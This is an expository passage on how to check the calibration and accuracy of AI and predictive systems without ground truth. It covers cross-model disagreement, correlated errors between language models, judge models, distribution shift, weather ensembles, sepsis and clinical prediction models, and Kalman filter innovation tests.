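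A second experiment varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Opening with "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and found that people's calibration and discrimination both improved, but the answers they chose for themselves were no more accurate. Few participants were experts. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right 39 percent of the time on the same questions.

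Wording matched to a model's confidence is only as informative as that confidence. It helped here because the confidence was informative, which the researchers knew from the answer key. With its wording matched in the same way, System B would tell its users "I am sure" every time.

### Combining people with AI

An operator might instead have people and AI answer separately and use the more confident answer, but the record of human-AI teams is discouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When the person was better alone, the team outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better alone, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54.

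Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, ask when a rule that uses only two answers and two confidence levels can beat the better answerer. On yes-or-no questions, such a rule has something to choose between only when the two disagree. One of the paper's examples has two radiologists who are each right 75 percent of the time. If e is their error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

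e² + ρ × e(1 − e).

With a correlation of 0.40, both are wrong on 13.75 percent of cases and they disagree on 22.5 percent. Someone who always sided with the right one would reach 86 percent accuracy. With a correlation of 0.80, they disagree on only 7.5 percent of cases, and the highest possible accuracy is 79 percent.

Real confidence is only weak evidence of which of them is right. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that no such rule can help above a certain correlation, and that the second pair is probably above it. This seems too strong, because in the usual version of the statistical model they use, two equally accurate people always gain something by pooling their evidence unless it is perfectly correlated. But the gain would be only about 0.2 percentage points for the second pair, compared with about 2 for the first, so the practical advice is the same.

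Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether confidence could be used to choose between a model's answers and people's answers on 952 questions covering general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 percent and a majority vote of people on 49.9 percent. The best confidence-based rule reached 69.3 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9 percent of the questions, so a perfect rule could have reached about 78 percent. Confidence didn't identify those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

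The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The participants were not experts, and experts might have caught more of the errors.

### Asking again, and asking other models

The easiest way to check a language model is *repeated sampling*, which means asking it the same question several times and measuring how consistent its answers are. This can expose guessing, but not errors the model makes consistently. Yax and colleagues found that on unfamiliar questions, even trained confidence estimates tend to follow the consistency of the model's answers.

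Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add other models to catch these errors. Their method, developed largely at MIT and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can score how similar two answers are. It then computes

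- self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers,
- total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of other models.

Suppose a model keeps giving the same wrong date. Its answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other, but only 0.40 to other models' answers. Self-disagreement is 0.05, which looks safe, while total disagreement is 0.60. The difference of 0.55 is a warning sign that can't be found by sampling the one model repeatedly.

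For a fair comparison, the researchers used ten answers in each case, either all from one model or two from each of five models. On average, total disagreement was better at separating right from wrong answers on all ten sets of tasks. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose by 0.15, and accuracy on the 80 percent of questions with the least disagreement rose from 66.2 to 69.2 percent. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another language model graded the answers, so its mistakes affect these figures.

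The method works best when a question has one correct answer that models phrase similarly. Two good summaries of an article may have little in common, so disagreement between them doesn't suggest an error. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models with similar training data may agree when they should be uncertain.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled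 for company and, where known, size and design.

This weakens the calculation that began this section. If both systems are wrong on 9 percent of cases but choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, their agreed answers are right 90 percent of the time instead of 98 percent. If they also tend to fail on the same cases, so that both are wrong on 20 percent, the figure falls to 83 percent. Agreement still helps, since each system alone is right 70 percent of the time. But an operator who assumed the systems were independent would expect 2 percent of agreed answers to be wrong, when the actual figure is 17 percent.

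Using more models doesn't necessarily make errors easier to spot. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the votes alone didn't show which answer was right.

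Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The human figure comes from earlier work on other questions, so the comparison is rough. A surprising event also makes every forecaster wrong at once, so their errors would be somewhat correlated even if they had no flaws in common.

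Choosing a model from another developer may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true. They read each model's verdict both from its text and from a probe on its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. As the formula for the two radiologists shows, much of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, which pairing different families doesn't lower. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found no benefit from using a judge from another family, though it compared only two judge models.

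Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that proves, without using outcomes, that two models share some errors. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because at least one of the claims must be false. In the experiments, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted in their text verdicts were false, and the check could certify that at least 11 percent were false.

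The check can't detect models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, since those verdicts look like correct ones. The researchers therefore trained a detector to find shared errors, using claims with known answers. Its AUROC was 0.82 on similar claims, but between 0.64 and 0.66 on new sets of claims.

### Models as judges

Many developers now have one model check another's work. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested six models as judges on 9,852 items, mostly texts written by language models. Human annotators had marked many of the errors, and researchers had inserted others. The judges were OpenAI's general model gpt-6-sol and five cheaper models that return only a verdict and a probability.

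The results below are for spotting answers that contradicted a source document or went beyond it. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of bad answers a judge flags and the share of good answers it passes.

| Judge | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| JEV | 79.4% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

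The three judges have about the same balanced accuracy but would behave very differently in use. If 100 of 1,000 answers were bad, gpt-6-sol would flag about 353 answers, but only 94 of those would be bad. Perplexity Decider would flag about 97, of which 68 or 69 would be bad, but it would miss more than 30 bad answers.

Detection rates also depend on the kind of error. JEV missed 49 percent of the contradictions in one collection of documents and 81 percent of those in a collection of step-by-step reasoning. For failures to follow instructions, gpt-6-sol's balanced accuracy was 78.9 percent, and no other judge exceeded 71.1 percent.

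Judges can be overconfident too, and in Liu and colleagues' tests the GPT-6 models were more overconfident than the others. Still, passing the best cheap judge's least confident verdicts to two other cheap judges raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five kinds of error. These gains are optimistic because the researchers used the same items to choose how many verdicts to pass on and to measure accuracy.

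A judge model's own mistakes also bias the scores it gives. Kim and colleagues used models' answers in place of an answer key and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence alone

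Statistical methods estimate a system's accuracy on new cases from its own confidence, without a second opinion. They are often used after a distribution shift, when the new cases differ from those the system was tested on. The system's average confidence is a reliable estimate of its accuracy only if the system is calibrated on the new cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a better method:

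1. Take some old cases with known outcomes, and find the confidence level that separates off as many outputs as were correct. If 800 of 1,000 outputs were correct, find the level that 800 of them exceed, such as 0.74.
2. Run the system on new cases without outcomes, and count the outputs with confidence above 0.74.
3. If 650 of 1,000 exceed it, estimate that accuracy has fallen to 65 percent.

This method uses the old outcomes to account for confidence that is generally too high or too low. In tests on image and text classifiers, with changes such as corrupted photographs and unfamiliar subgroups, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

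The same paper proves that neither this method nor any other can work in all circumstances. The argument takes four steps:

1. The operator has the old cases with their outcomes, and the new inputs with the system's answers and confidence figures.
2. Imagine two worlds in which all of this is the same, but the true answers to the new cases differ. The system is right on 95 percent of the new cases in one world and 70 percent in the other, like systems A and B.
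3. Any estimate made without new outcomes is a calculation from what the operator has. That is the same in both worlds, so the estimate is the same too.
4. The estimate is therefore wrong in at least one world. The best compromise, 82.5 percent, is off by 12.5 points in both.

Neither a better formula nor more new cases without outcomes will help. Garg and colleagues state that if nothing is known about the classifier, its accuracy on new cases can be worked out only if the available data and the operator's assumptions determine how the true answers depend on the inputs in those cases. Anyone who knew this relationship could also write down the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that predictor.

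### Assumptions that restore the estimate

The true answers could change while the inputs look the same. Garg and colleagues show that an operator can face this problem when deciding which of two common kinds of shift has occurred.

- Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but a given input has the same chance of each true answer as before. The new inputs must also be of kinds that appeared among the old ones.
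- Under *label shift*, the mix of true answers changes, but cases with a given true answer look the same as before.

Suppose a program diagnoses a disease whenever a scan is abnormal. In the past, 10 percent of patients had the disease, and the scan was abnormal for 80 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy. Now the share of abnormal scans has jumped from 17 to 45 percent. There may be an outbreak, which would be a label shift. Or other clinics may have started referring patients because their scans are abnormal, which would be a covariate shift.

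| Per 1,000 patients | Before | Now, if there is an outbreak | Now, if clinics select by scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans | 170 | 450 | 450 |
| Sick, with an abnormal scan | 80 | 400 | 212 |
| Sick, with a clear scan | 20 | 100 | 13 |
| Correct diagnoses | 890 | 850 | 749 |

The program receives the same scans and reports the same confidence in either case, but its accuracy is 85 percent in one and 75 percent in the other. If the operator knows which kind of shift has occurred, they can calculate the right figure from the earlier outcomes. Under covariate shift, the operator gives more weight to earlier patients with abnormal scans until the mix of scans matches the new one. Under label shift, the operator works out how common the disease must now be to produce 45 percent abnormal scans, and gives more weight to earlier patients who had the disease.

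Calibration error can be estimated in the same way. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) do this in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* by weighting old cases to match the estimated new mix of true answers. Their estimates were reliable on sets of photographs whose mix they had changed themselves. This confirms that the method works under label shift, but an operator can't use that result to determine whether a real shift is a label shift.

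AI judges raise the same difficulty. If gpt-6-sol flags 35.3 percent of a batch of answers, an operator who trusts the rates in the table of judges can calculate that about 10 percent are bad:

(0.353 − 0.288) / (0.941 − 0.288) ≈ 0.10.

But if the judge now flags 35 percent of good answers because the subject is unfamiliar, the same number of flags means that almost no answers are bad.

Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, for example, the new inputs must be some mixture of the old sick and healthy patients, so a kind of scan that neither group ever produced would refute it. Only data with outcomes can show that the chance of disease given a particular scan has stayed the same, but a few outcomes can be enough. If the hospital did a definitive test on 20 new patients with abnormal scans, it would expect to find about 18 sick in an outbreak and about 9 if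 clinics were selecting patients by scan. A result far from both would suggest that neither assumption holds.

### Choosing what to check, and when

These methods are much better at showing an operator which answers to check than at certifying a system. If 100 of 1,000 answers are bad and a reviewer has time to check about 97, choosing at random would find about 10 of the bad ones. Checking the answers that Perplexity Decider flagged would find 68 or 69, if its detection rates held. Disagreement between models can also guide the reviewer. The ranking can save time without being calibrated, because the reviewer checks whether each selected answer is right.

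Methods that don't check outcomes can also give early warning. If two systems disagree on 15 percent of questions that have one right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 15 percent. If they disagreed on only 5 percent last month, the operator has a good reason to collect outcomes before any complaints arrive. A sudden fall in confidence, or in an accuracy estimate based on it, is also a reason to collect outcomes.

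The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence, because models that make the same error agree with each other, and a system can stay confident while its accuracy falls. Reviewers who check only the cases that raise a warning will never see those errors, so they also need to check a random sample of the other cases.

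## Records from deployed systems: weather forecasts and hospital predictions

A weather service can check every forecast it makes, usually within days. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right, or never find out, and acting on the prediction may change the outcome. Both have relied on numerical predictions for years, and their records show how much it helps to compare predictions with outcomes outside the laboratory.

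### Weather forecasts

The US National Weather Service began adding a probability of rain to its public forecasts in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described US programs in which human forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. They concluded that such forecasts can be calibrated. A review of research up to 1980, *Calibration of Probabilities* (1981), called weather forecasters "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically had several years' practice giving probabilities.

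Forecasting centers now get most of their probabilities from an *ensemble*, a set of computer forecasts that start from slightly different estimates of the current atmosphere or vary at random along the way. If 15 of 50 forecasts have rain in Paris on Thursday, the chance of rain is 30 percent. For quantities such as temperature, the centers compare two numbers over many days:

- the *spread*, which is the standard deviation of the forecasts around their average,
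- the *error*, which is the root mean squared difference between that average and what happened.

If the real atmosphere behaves like one more member of the ensemble, the spread and the error should be nearly equal. If the spread is 2 degrees but the error is 3, and both follow a bell curve, the ensemble's 90 percent range will contain the temperature only 73 percent of the time, so the ensemble is overconfident. If the spread is 3 degrees and the error is 2, the range will contain the temperature almost 99 percent of the time, so the ensemble is underconfident.

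Ensembles built with machine learning have had both faults. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs AIFS, a model trained on decades of past weather. Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first models of this kind learned by minimizing the squared error of a single forecast. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a blurred average of the two paths. Blurred forecasts resemble one another, so the ensemble's spread is too small. A slide in Clare's *AIFS a data driven probabilistic weather forecasting system*, with the label "Overconfident!", shows an early AIFS ensemble whose spread was much smaller than its error.

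ECMWF then trained an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, on a proper score that compares a whole set of forecasts with the outcome. The new system began regular service on July 1, 2025, and ECMWF runs its 51 forecasts alongside those of an older physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). In a test of about 730 start times over one year, AIFS ENS was up to 25 percent better than the older ensemble for conditions well above the ground. But its spread was now larger than its error for several of those quantities. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* shows this for forecasts of temperature about 1.5 kilometers up, two to eight days ahead. Lang and Magnusson think the likely cause is that AIFS ENS used starting variations from the older ensemble, whose forecasts have larger errors. These results are for the first version, which ECMWF has since upgraded (*Implementation of AIFS ENS v2*).

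Making physics-based forecasts more accurate can also upset their calibration. ECMWF's Newsletter 187 reports that errors in three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone position were the smallest so far, but the ensemble's spread in position went from too small to too large.

Average spread can match average error even if the spread is the same every day, but a constant spread can't be used to identify difficult forecasts. Centers therefore also check whether the error is larger on days when the spread is larger, which is the ensemble version of discrimination. In a 2026 presentation, Haiden reported that the spread of ECMWF's near-ground temperature forecasts was a useful predictor of day-to-day changes in error five days ahead.

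Even in weather forecasting, how well a model scores can depend on which record of the outcomes is used. When Lang and Magnusson checked forecasts against ECMWF's *analysis*, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere, AIFS ENS sometimes looked worse than the physics-based ensemble in the first days of a forecast. The disadvantage disappeared when they used readings from weather stations and balloons instead. The analysis combines observations with a short forecast from the physics-based model, which probably gives that model an advantage.

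### Is it the feedback?

Weather forecasters find out whether the weather they predicted occurred. They also answer the same kind of question every day, so they soon have hundreds of outcomes for each level of probability, and the laws of physics don't change from year to year. Because they have all of these advantages, we can't tell from a good forecasting record which one mattered most.

The history of AIFS suggests that repetition, stable physics and known outcomes aren't enough to produce calibrated forecasts. The early models had all three, having learned from decades of weather governed by the same physics, but their ensembles were still overconfident. ECMWF had to change the model's design and train it with a score that rewards a range matching the actual uncertainty. It then needed further outcomes to find that the range had become too wide.

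Foster and Vohra's method produces calibrated forecasts even when an opponent controls the weather, so in theory, a forecaster that keeps learning the outcomes can be calibrated without stable physics.

The most plausible explanation is that feedback reveals miscalibration, repeated forecasts reveal it quickly, and the physics is stable enough that last year's correction still works this year. Repetition helps less with rare events. In April 2025, a storm dropped as much as 446 millimeters of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Both ECMWF ensembles gave early warning of a possible extreme event but underestimated the peak, and one such storm provides far too little data for recalibration.

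### Predicting sepsis

Hospitals often lack all these advantages. A well-studied example is the prediction of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and others published an *external validation* of the model, a test on patients whose data were not used to build it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this study and later ones at other health systems found poor discrimination and poor calibration. It suggests several possible reasons, including that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis,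 so a score that rises after the order gives them little new information.

In 2022, Epic released a new version that each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organizations still had the original. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, 7,401 of which met the criteria for sepsis. Both models scored every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, but staff received alerts only from the new one. The researchers ignored scores after sepsis began. At each site, they found the cut-off at which the new model would flag 60 percent of sepsis cases before onset.

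| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Individual scores above the cut-off that sepsis followed | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

The new model outperformed the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Still, staff using the new model would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

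The model also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis before the model had given them a usable score, which removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the cut-off there catches about 42 percent of cases instead of 60 percent.

A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's cut-off. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60 percent of the cases that the study counted. The scores are also too high if doctors read them as percentages, since sepsis followed only 14 percent of the scores above 37 at Emory. This is only a rough check of calibration, because Epic may not intend the scores as probabilities and patients with long stays contribute many scores each.

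The model can affect which patients are recorded as having sepsis, whereas a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient's organs were failing and staff had ordered antibiotics and a culture, which tests for infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a doubtful case can be recorded as a correct prediction. If a low score reassures the doctor and nobody treats the infection, the patient is never counted as having sepsis and the low score looks correct.

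Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may have inflated the model's accuracy, but note that sepsis rates stayed close to historical ones and that hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model. This is only partly reassuring, because the total could stay steady if alerts led doctors to record extra cases while low scores led them to miss others. The original model's alerts could also have affected the historical rates. Because only the new model's alerts reached doctors, any such effect would also favor it in the comparison. The new model is probably still better, given how large the difference is, but the study didn't measure whether it saves lives.

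Most models get less scrutiny than this. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in intensive-care patients with sepsis. Only 38 reported calibration, 27 reported an external validation, and 3 tested a model on new patients as they arrived.

### A new hospital or a new year

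A model can still distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients at a new hospital while its predicted risks are badly wrong. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, built a model to predict which thyroid cancers will stop responding to radioactive iodine, a standard treatment. They trained it on 212 patients at a hospital in Nanjing, then tested it on 90 others from the same hospital and 122 from a hospital in Zhenjiang.

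| | Same hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |
| Average predicted risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Patients whose cancer stopped responding | 14 of 90 (15.6%) | 18 of 122 (14.8%) |
| Cases, as a multiple of the number predicted | 2.129 | 0.613 |

At the new hospital, the model predicted about 29 cases and 18 occurred. If its predicted risks had been accurate, the total would typically have differed from 29 by about three through chance. The 43 patients in its high-risk group had an average predicted risk of 68 percent, but 37 percent became cases. A doctor using the model only to decide whom to watch most closely would still have done well, because 16 of the 18 cases were in that group.

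The model was already poorly calibrated at the first hospital. Its slope there was very low, which means that its risks were too extreme, probably because it had only 32 cases to learn from. It gave 61 patients there a risk that rounds to zero, and two of them became cases. The move reversed the direction of the average error, with the average predicted risk going from less than half the true rate to about 1.6 times the true rate. One likely reason for the reversal is that a mutation associated with higher risk was present in 24 percent of patients at the new hospital but only 7.5 percent of those in the training data. Recalibrating on the first hospital's test results would have raised the average risk and made the error at the second hospital worse.

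Calibration can also worsen at a hospital that keeps the same model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) reports that researchers have documented falling accuracy in many areas of medicine, with both simple regressions and advanced machine learning. Treatments, patients and record systems change. For example, a model may receive the wrong inputs after a switch to a new data standard, until someone corrects the error.

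The speed of decay varies. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a risk score used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration. It treats the change between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic began, as a separate, sudden kind of drift. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a Japanese study that built readmission models from 2015–2017 data and tested them on 2018–2019 data. Calibration slopes were between 0.88 and 1.05, close to the ideal of 1. The review did not formally assess the quality of its sources, and neither example tracks calibration month by month. The evidence does not establish a standard rate of decay that a hospital could use to schedule its next check.

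### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 20 percent chance of relapse within two years. If half of the relapses happen in the first year, an operator who checks the results after one year will see 100 relapses and may conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk. Counting only patients whose outcomes are settled would mislead the operator more. Patients who are still well could relapse in the second year, so the only settled outcomes are the 100 relapses, and the relapse rate looks like 100 percent.

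The operator can wait the full two years or compare the one-year results with a separate one-year prediction. Waiting gives a fair test, but of a model and treatments that are by then two years old. A similar delay may have affected Tan and colleagues' results. Median follow-up was at least 33 months at the first hospital but only 16 months at the new one, so some of the new hospital's missing cases may not have appeared yet.

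Other outcomes stay unknown because the decision prevents anyone from seeing them. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose a lender's model gives 600 applicants a 5 percent risk of default and 400 a 30 percent risk, and the lender approves only the first group. Thirty borrowers default, as predicted. The lender's records would be the same whether the true risk among the other 400 is 30 percent or 10 percent. If it is 10 percent, the lender has turned away 360 people who would have repaid.

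Approving a few of the high-risk applicants doesn't solve the problem if staff choose them. Suppose loan officers approve 50 of the 400 applicants because those 50 have good references, and five default. The lender might then lower its risk estimate for the whole group to 10 percent, although the 350 without good references could be much riskier. The lender needs outcomes from applicants selected at random. A hospital that does biopsies only when a doctor is worried can make the same error.

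### Predictions that change the outcome

Even complete and prompt outcome records can mislead when people act on a prediction. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40 percent risk of a heart attack if untreated. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30 percent, and the treatment halves the risk, so 20 of the 100 have a heart attack. An operator who recalibrates the model on this result will lower its prediction for such patients from 40 percent to 20. The next 100 similar patients will then fall below the threshold and go untreated.

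| Group of 100 patients | Stated risk | Treated? | Heart attacks | Risk after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | 20 | 20% |
| Second | 20% | No | 40 | 40% |
| Third | 40% | Yes | 20 | 20% |
| Fourth | 20% | No | 40 | 40% |

Every other group has 20 avoidable heart attacks. Using the average of all past groups doesn't help, because the stated risk settles close to 30 percent, sometimes just above the threshold and sometimes not, and doctors treat about half the groups. Overall, 30 percent of patients have heart attacks, so the model looks calibrated if the operator pools these nearly equal forecasts, even though 30 percent is neither the risk with treatment nor the risk without it.

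The first group's result doesn't prove that the original 40 percent was right, either. Twenty heart attacks could mean that the treatment halved a 40 percent risk, or that the risk was always 20 percent and the treatment did nothing. The operator needs to know what happens to similar patients without treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) suggests that this problem may be one reason hospitals have seldom adopted accurate models. Intensive-care models usually predict conditions that doctors can alter between the prediction and the outcome.

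A model can do harm even as its predictive record improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical center that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumors, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

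With 100 patients of each kind, and assuming that radiotherapy extends life only for those with fast-growing tumors, the numbers might be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumors | 50 | 30 |
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumors | 70 | 70 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's discrimination improves because the two groups now differ more. Discrimination can also worsen when a model helps patients. Suppose 100 high-risk patients would have 40 heart attacks and 100 low-risk patients would have 10. If doctors start treating the high-risk group and its heart attacks fall to 20, AUROC drops from 0.70 to 0.60. Someone who judged both models by AUROC would keep the harmful one instead of the useful one.

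A calibration check would reveal both changes. The radiotherapy model predicted that 50 of the patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, but only 30 did. The heart attack model predicted 40 events, but only 20 occurred. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for settings with two kinds of patients, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. A model that was calibrated before doctors used it stays calibrated afterward only if, for each kind of patient, the treatment stayed the same or made no difference. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after is useless for treatment decisions.

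This conclusion is too strong outside their simple case. If a group with a stated risk of 40 percent contains two equally common kinds of patient, and treatment lowers the risk to 20 percent for one and raises it to 60 percent for the other, the model stays calibrated while its use helps some patients and harms others. The result also doesn't apply to predictions that can't affect their outcomes. A rain forecast can stay calibrated for decades and still be useful, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains.

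Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize US and European regulators because their guidance for monitoring medical AI centers on predictive performance. They want hospitals to track which treatments patients receive and how patients fare, including in important subgroups. Comparing results before and after a model is introduced can reveal harm, but other changes in care over the same period can also affect the results. They consider the best test to be a *cluster randomized trial*, in which randomly chosen caregivers get the model and others don't. If patients do better with the caregivers who have it, using the model helps, regardless of how its AUROC changes.

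They also recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. For the heart attack patients, such a model would predict a 40 percent risk without treatment and a 20 percent risk with it. Twenty heart attacks among 100 treated patients would then confirm the 20 percent figure without contradicting the 40 percent figure, so the operator would have no reason to withdraw the treatment. But once doctors treat everyone in the group, new outcomes cannot test the 40 percent figure. It has to come from older records, which go out of date, or from a trial that leaves some patients untreated, which is hard to justify once doctors are confident that the treatment works.

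## Monitoring a running system by its prediction errors

Outcomes arrive much faster in some fields than in medicine. A boat's navigation system gets a new position reading every second, and a bank learns each evening how much it lost that day. Engineers and bank supervisors each use this quick feedback in a routine test for overconfidence. Both tests compare a system's prediction errors with the errors its stated uncertainty implies, and the operator of an AI system can adapt them.

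### How a Kalman filter computes its uncertainty

A *Kalman filter* is a program that estimates a changing quantity, such as a boat's position, from noisy readings. The simplest version tracks position along a line. It keeps an estimate x and a variance P, whose square root is the standard deviation that the filter reports for its estimate. For each new reading z, it goes through four steps:

1. Predict the new position. If the object should be standing still, x stays the same and P grows by Q, an allowance for unexpected movement.
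2. Compute S = P + R, where R is the variance of the sensor's noise. S is the variance that the gap between reading and prediction should have.
3. Move the estimate toward the reading by K(z − x), where K = P/S.
4. Reduce P to (1 − K)P.

The reading appears only in the third step. Engineers choose Q and R in advance, so they could calculate every future value of P before switching the sensor on. The reported uncertainty therefore shrinks as calculated, even if the model is wrong.

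Suppose a crew anchors a boat and sets Q to zero because the boat shouldn't move. The readings have a standard deviation of 10 meters, so after n readings the filter reports a standard deviation of 10/√n meters for its estimate. But the anchor has slipped, and the boat drifts one meter between readings. With Q at zero, the estimate is just the average of all the readings, so it falls further behind the boat's true position with each one.

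| Readings | Standard deviation the filter reports | Distance the estimate lags behind the boat, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 0 m |
| 25 | 2 m | 12 m |
| 100 | 1 m | 49.5 m |

In nonlinear problems, P also depends on the filter's own estimates, but it can still be too small. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) deals with robots that build a map while locating themselves on it. Such a robot senses only where things are relative to itself, so its readings contain no information about which way the whole map faces. The usual filter treats some readings as if they did, and so reports too little uncertainty.

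### The innovation test

The boat's drift shows up in the *innovation*, the filter's prediction error, which is the measured value minus the predicted one, or z − x. If the filter's uncertainty is right, the squared innovation divided by S averages 1, so 20 of these values should sum to about 20. If the noise also follows a bell curve, the sum has a *chi-square distribution* with 20 degrees of freedom and exceeds 31.4 only 5 percent of the time. If the innovations are three times their expected size, each term averages 9 and the sum is about 180, far above that limit.

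*Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes a version of the test for running systems that uses a moving window of recent readings. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), an average ratio above 1 means that the filter is overconfident or biased, and one below 1 means that it is too pessimistic. Engineers who want to detect both faults use both a lower and an upper limit, as *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) does. For 20 readings, the two-sided 95 percent limits on the sum of the ratios are 9.6 and 34.2.

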